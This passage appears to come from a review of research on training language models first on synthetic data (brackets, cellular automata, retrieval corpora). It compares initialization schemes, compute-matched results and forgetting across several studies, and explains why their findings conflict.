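Automata have no grammar but worked about as well as brackets, so a formal grammar isn't necessary. The table is less helpful for choosing between grammar and retrieval, because Set worsened both scores and the other three sources improved both.

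Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that Set failed because a model can delete duplicates by recording which tokens it has seen, without locating any particular position. But the model must also write out the remaining tokens in their original order, so it has to find where it left off in the input and continue from there, which is a retrieval task. In Jiang and colleagues' small networks, attention layers trained on Set had raised recall from 11% to 89%.

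The Set models may have trained badly. On Marin, their deficit averaged 7.8 points, with a standard deviation of 6.7 points between checkpoints, while the other sources varied by less than one point. The models may also have trained on too much Set data. Jiang and colleagues found that too much training on Set made transfer worse, and they used less than a tenth as many tokens. However, Cheng and colleagues trained on an even larger amount of Set, Sort and Union without similar damage.

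#### The text that follows

Code and mathematics also require a model to keep track of nested structure and earlier names, so they might make brackets redundant. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this by changing the contents of the Marin mixture for the 3-billion-weight model:

| Training text | Benchmark gain from brackets |
|---|---|
| Marin, with 1.3% mathematics | +1.9 |
| Marin, with 17% mathematics | +2.0 |
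| Only its web text | +1.5 |
| Only educational web text | +1.0 |
| Only its code and mathematics | +0.2 |

More mathematics made no difference, but removing all the web text nearly eliminated the gain. The benchmarks are in ordinary English, so a model trained on 82% code and 18% mathematics is poorly prepared for them with or without brackets, and they could easily miss a gain in programming. The result therefore doesn't establish that brackets only help a model learn from web text. Jiang and colleagues measured the benefit on code itself and found that procedural data helped models learn it.

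The failure on OLMo3 remains unexplained. The version of Marin with 17% mathematics has the same share of web text as OLMo3, yet brackets helped on that version. OLMo3 also contains 12.6% scanned academic papers, which nobody has tested separately.

### A better start for the baseline

Stern and colleagues first replicated the cellular automaton experiment. They trained a 400-million-weight model on about 9 billion tokens of web text, with or without 164 million automaton tokens beforehand. The automaton tokens improved perplexity by 5.4%, compared with the 8.6% that Lee and colleagues had reported for this setup. Stern and colleagues attribute the difference to details they had to guess, such as the exact shape of the model.

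Reducing the standard deviation of the initial embeddings from 1 to 0.02, the scale of the weights in the body, improved the baseline by 9.0%, and the automata's advantage disappeared.

They also tried a "spectral" scheme, which sets the standard deviation of each weight matrix from its numbers of inputs and outputs:

$$\sigma = \frac{\min\left(1, \sqrt{d_\text{out}/d_\text{in}}\right)}{\sqrt{d_\text{in}}}$$

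A matrix with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs gets a standard deviation of 0.031, while one with 4,096 inputs and 1,024 outputs gets 0.008. The scheme also sets the last matrix in each attention and MLP layer to zero, so these layers contribute nothing at first. Although it keeps the embeddings' standard deviation at 1, the scheme improved the baseline and narrowed the gap. Performance therefore depends on how well the scales of the different parts fit together rather than on the size of the embeddings alone, much as Wu, Li and Liang found for T5.

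Stern and colleagues acknowledge that in this experiment they didn't search for the best amount of automaton data under the new initialization, so a different amount might still have helped. They addressed this in their next experiment by searching for the best settings of each method.

#### Extra synthetic training

For that experiment, they trained a 336-million-parameter model on 50 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens of text, plus any synthetic data. They tried three initializations and a range of amounts of synthetic data. They used crossing brackets of 128 types and called them "*k*-Dyck", although most other papers use that name for nested brackets.

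With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, both brackets and automata lowered the loss below that of the best baseline. So initialization doesn't explain the whole gain, and synthetic data can help when text is very scarce. With a billion tokens, neither beat the baseline that used the spectral scheme, but the gain remained under the other two schemes.

With 50 million tokens of text, the best automaton phase found in the search used 500 million tokens, ten times as many as the text. With a billion tokens of text, the best bracket phase lasted only 5 million tokens, or about 20 steps, at a learning rate more than 3,000 times lower than the one for text. So short a phase at so low a learning rate can hardly have changed the weights, so the best setting was in effect to skip the brackets.

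### Equal compute

Stern and colleagues then ran compute-matched comparisons, in which synthetic data took between 1% and 10% of a fixed number of arithmetic operations.

They added a third synthetic source, which is directly relevant to the retrieval account. Each document declares names with values and later refers back to them. For example, a document might declare that *r* has the value *Q S T*, declare several other names, and then refer to *r*, so the model has to recall *Q S T*. Names can also go out of use when a section closes, like local variables in a program.

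With plenty of text available, the losses in bits per byte were as follows. The middle columns are total budgets in arithmetic operations, and each first phase took 5% of the budget:

| First phase | 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9794 | 0.9234 | 0.8733 |
| Web text (C4) | 0.9804 | 0.9238 | 0.8735 |
| Code | 0.9822 | 0.9270 | 0.8753 |
| Names and values | 0.9827 | 0.9265 | 0.8758 |
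| Crossing brackets | 0.9828 | 0.9270 | 0.8763 |
| Cellular automata | 0.9830 | 0.9272 | 0.8765 |

Every synthetic source gave a higher loss than using the whole budget for text, though by less than half a percent. Based on the trend across the three budgets, using 5% less compute would raise the loss by about 0.3%, close to the increase from the synthetic phases. At these budgets, the synthetic phases therefore did little harm but had no measurable benefit.

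The retrieval corpus did no better than the others, which counts against the idea that practicing retrieval is enough to produce a gain. But Stern and colleagues didn't try the retrieval corpus as an extra phase with very little text, the setting where brackets and automata had helped.

Two further tests covered situations in which synthetic data might have a better chance:

- **Scarce text.** The model had only 100 million distinct tokens and had to reuse them to fill its compute budget. Even so, repeating the text lowered the loss more than any synthetic source did.
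- **Long training.** A model with 881 million weights trained on 50 billion tokens, or 57 per weight. Replacing 1% of them with brackets or automata improved neither the loss nor the average score on CORE, a set of 22 benchmarks.

A few benchmark results were better. At the smallest budget with plenty of text, the retrieval corpus raised the CORE score from 0.088 to 0.108 (0 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Web text as a first phase raised it to 0.106, so the gain wasn't specific to synthetic data. The gain disappeared at the larger budgets.

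A language model proposed the settings, with at most 30 trials per search. The search may have slightly favored the baseline, because the synthetic methods had twice as many settings to tune. On the other hand, in the test with scarce text, Stern and colleagues ran the search with two optimizers for the synthetic phase and reported the better result.

#### Forgetting and interleaving

To find out why the synthetic phase didn't help, the researchers tracked the models' loss on the synthetic data after the switch to text. The switch usually involves a new vocabulary, which makes this measurement impossible, so they used one vocabulary for both phases. Loss on automata, brackets and code began to rise as soon as training on text started.

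They then mixed the same sources into every batch at 5%, instead of putting them all at the beginning. The models kept improving on the synthetic data throughout training. Their loss on web text was somewhat lower than with a separate first phase, but the difference was not significant for every source. They did not tune these runs separately.

Stern and colleagues take the forgetting as a sign that whatever the models learned may not survive. But a model that never sees brackets again will probably stop predicting them, which would raise the loss even if the useful attention heads were intact. Stern and colleagues reply that this can't fully explain the forgetting of code, because its names and comments share most of their tokens with ordinary text. That is a fair point, but it shows only that the model lost some of what it knew about code. Fittschen and colleagues found that induction heads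 from the first phase stayed in place after 100 million words of new text. A mechanism can therefore survive after training on its original task ends, and the loss on that task is a poor guide to whether it has.

### Why the two later studies disagree

Yamaguchi and colleagues report gains that last through 100 billion tokens, and Stern and colleagues found none beyond 100 million. Their designs differ in many ways:

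| | Yamaguchi and colleagues | Stern and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic phase | Extra | Extra in one experiment, otherwise part of the budget |
| Initialization | One scheme | Three schemes, then the spectral one |
| Embeddings after the first phase | Kept | Replaced |
| Optimizer for text | AdamW | Mostly Muon |
| Learning rate | The same with and without brackets | Tuned for each method |
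| Control on natural text | Restarted after 500 steps | One unbroken schedule |
| Main measure | Benchmark scores | Bits per byte |
| Runs | Mostly one | Three seeds |

Compute accounting probably explains little, though it is the most obvious candidate. The bracket phase in the larger models added 5% to a 21-billion-token run. When the baseline on Marin went from 21 to 42 billion tokens, its average score rose by 3.7 points, so 5% more text would add perhaps 0.3 points. The gain from brackets was several times that. In the 100-billion-token runs, the extra phase was only 1% of training.

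Similarly, the restart may have weakened the control on natural text. But an unbroken schedule would amount to training the control 5% longer, which again would improve it by only a fraction of a point.

**Loss and benchmark scores** don't always improve together. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, models with the same perplexity differed by seven points on a set of language tasks. Yamaguchi and colleagues don't claim improved validation loss, so both studies could be right about what they measured. That doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because CORE shares six of the ten benchmarks, including LAMBADA and HellaSwag. In the 50-billion-token test, the CORE scores were 0.263 without synthetic data, 0.264 with automata and 0.262 with brackets. A gain of 1.3 points in accuracy would have added at least 0.013 to the CORE score, somewhat more than the spread between seeds, so the test would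 probably have detected it.

Initialization seems the most likely explanation. In the smaller models, whether brackets helped at a billion tokens depended entirely on the initialization scheme, and the larger models used only one scheme. One objection is that 500 steps of ordinary text should repair poor starting weights as well as brackets do, yet those steps barely helped in the larger models. But text didn't help as a first phase in Lee and colleagues' experiments either, and in the replication a different initialization was enough to remove the advantage of automata. Repeating the three-seed Marin experiment with the spectral scheme would do much to settle this.

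The training text could also contribute. Stern and colleagues trained on FineWeb, a general web corpus. Among Yamaguchi and colleagues' results with web text alone, the gain was smallest on FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb. They found no gain on OLMo3 with their 3-billion-weight model.
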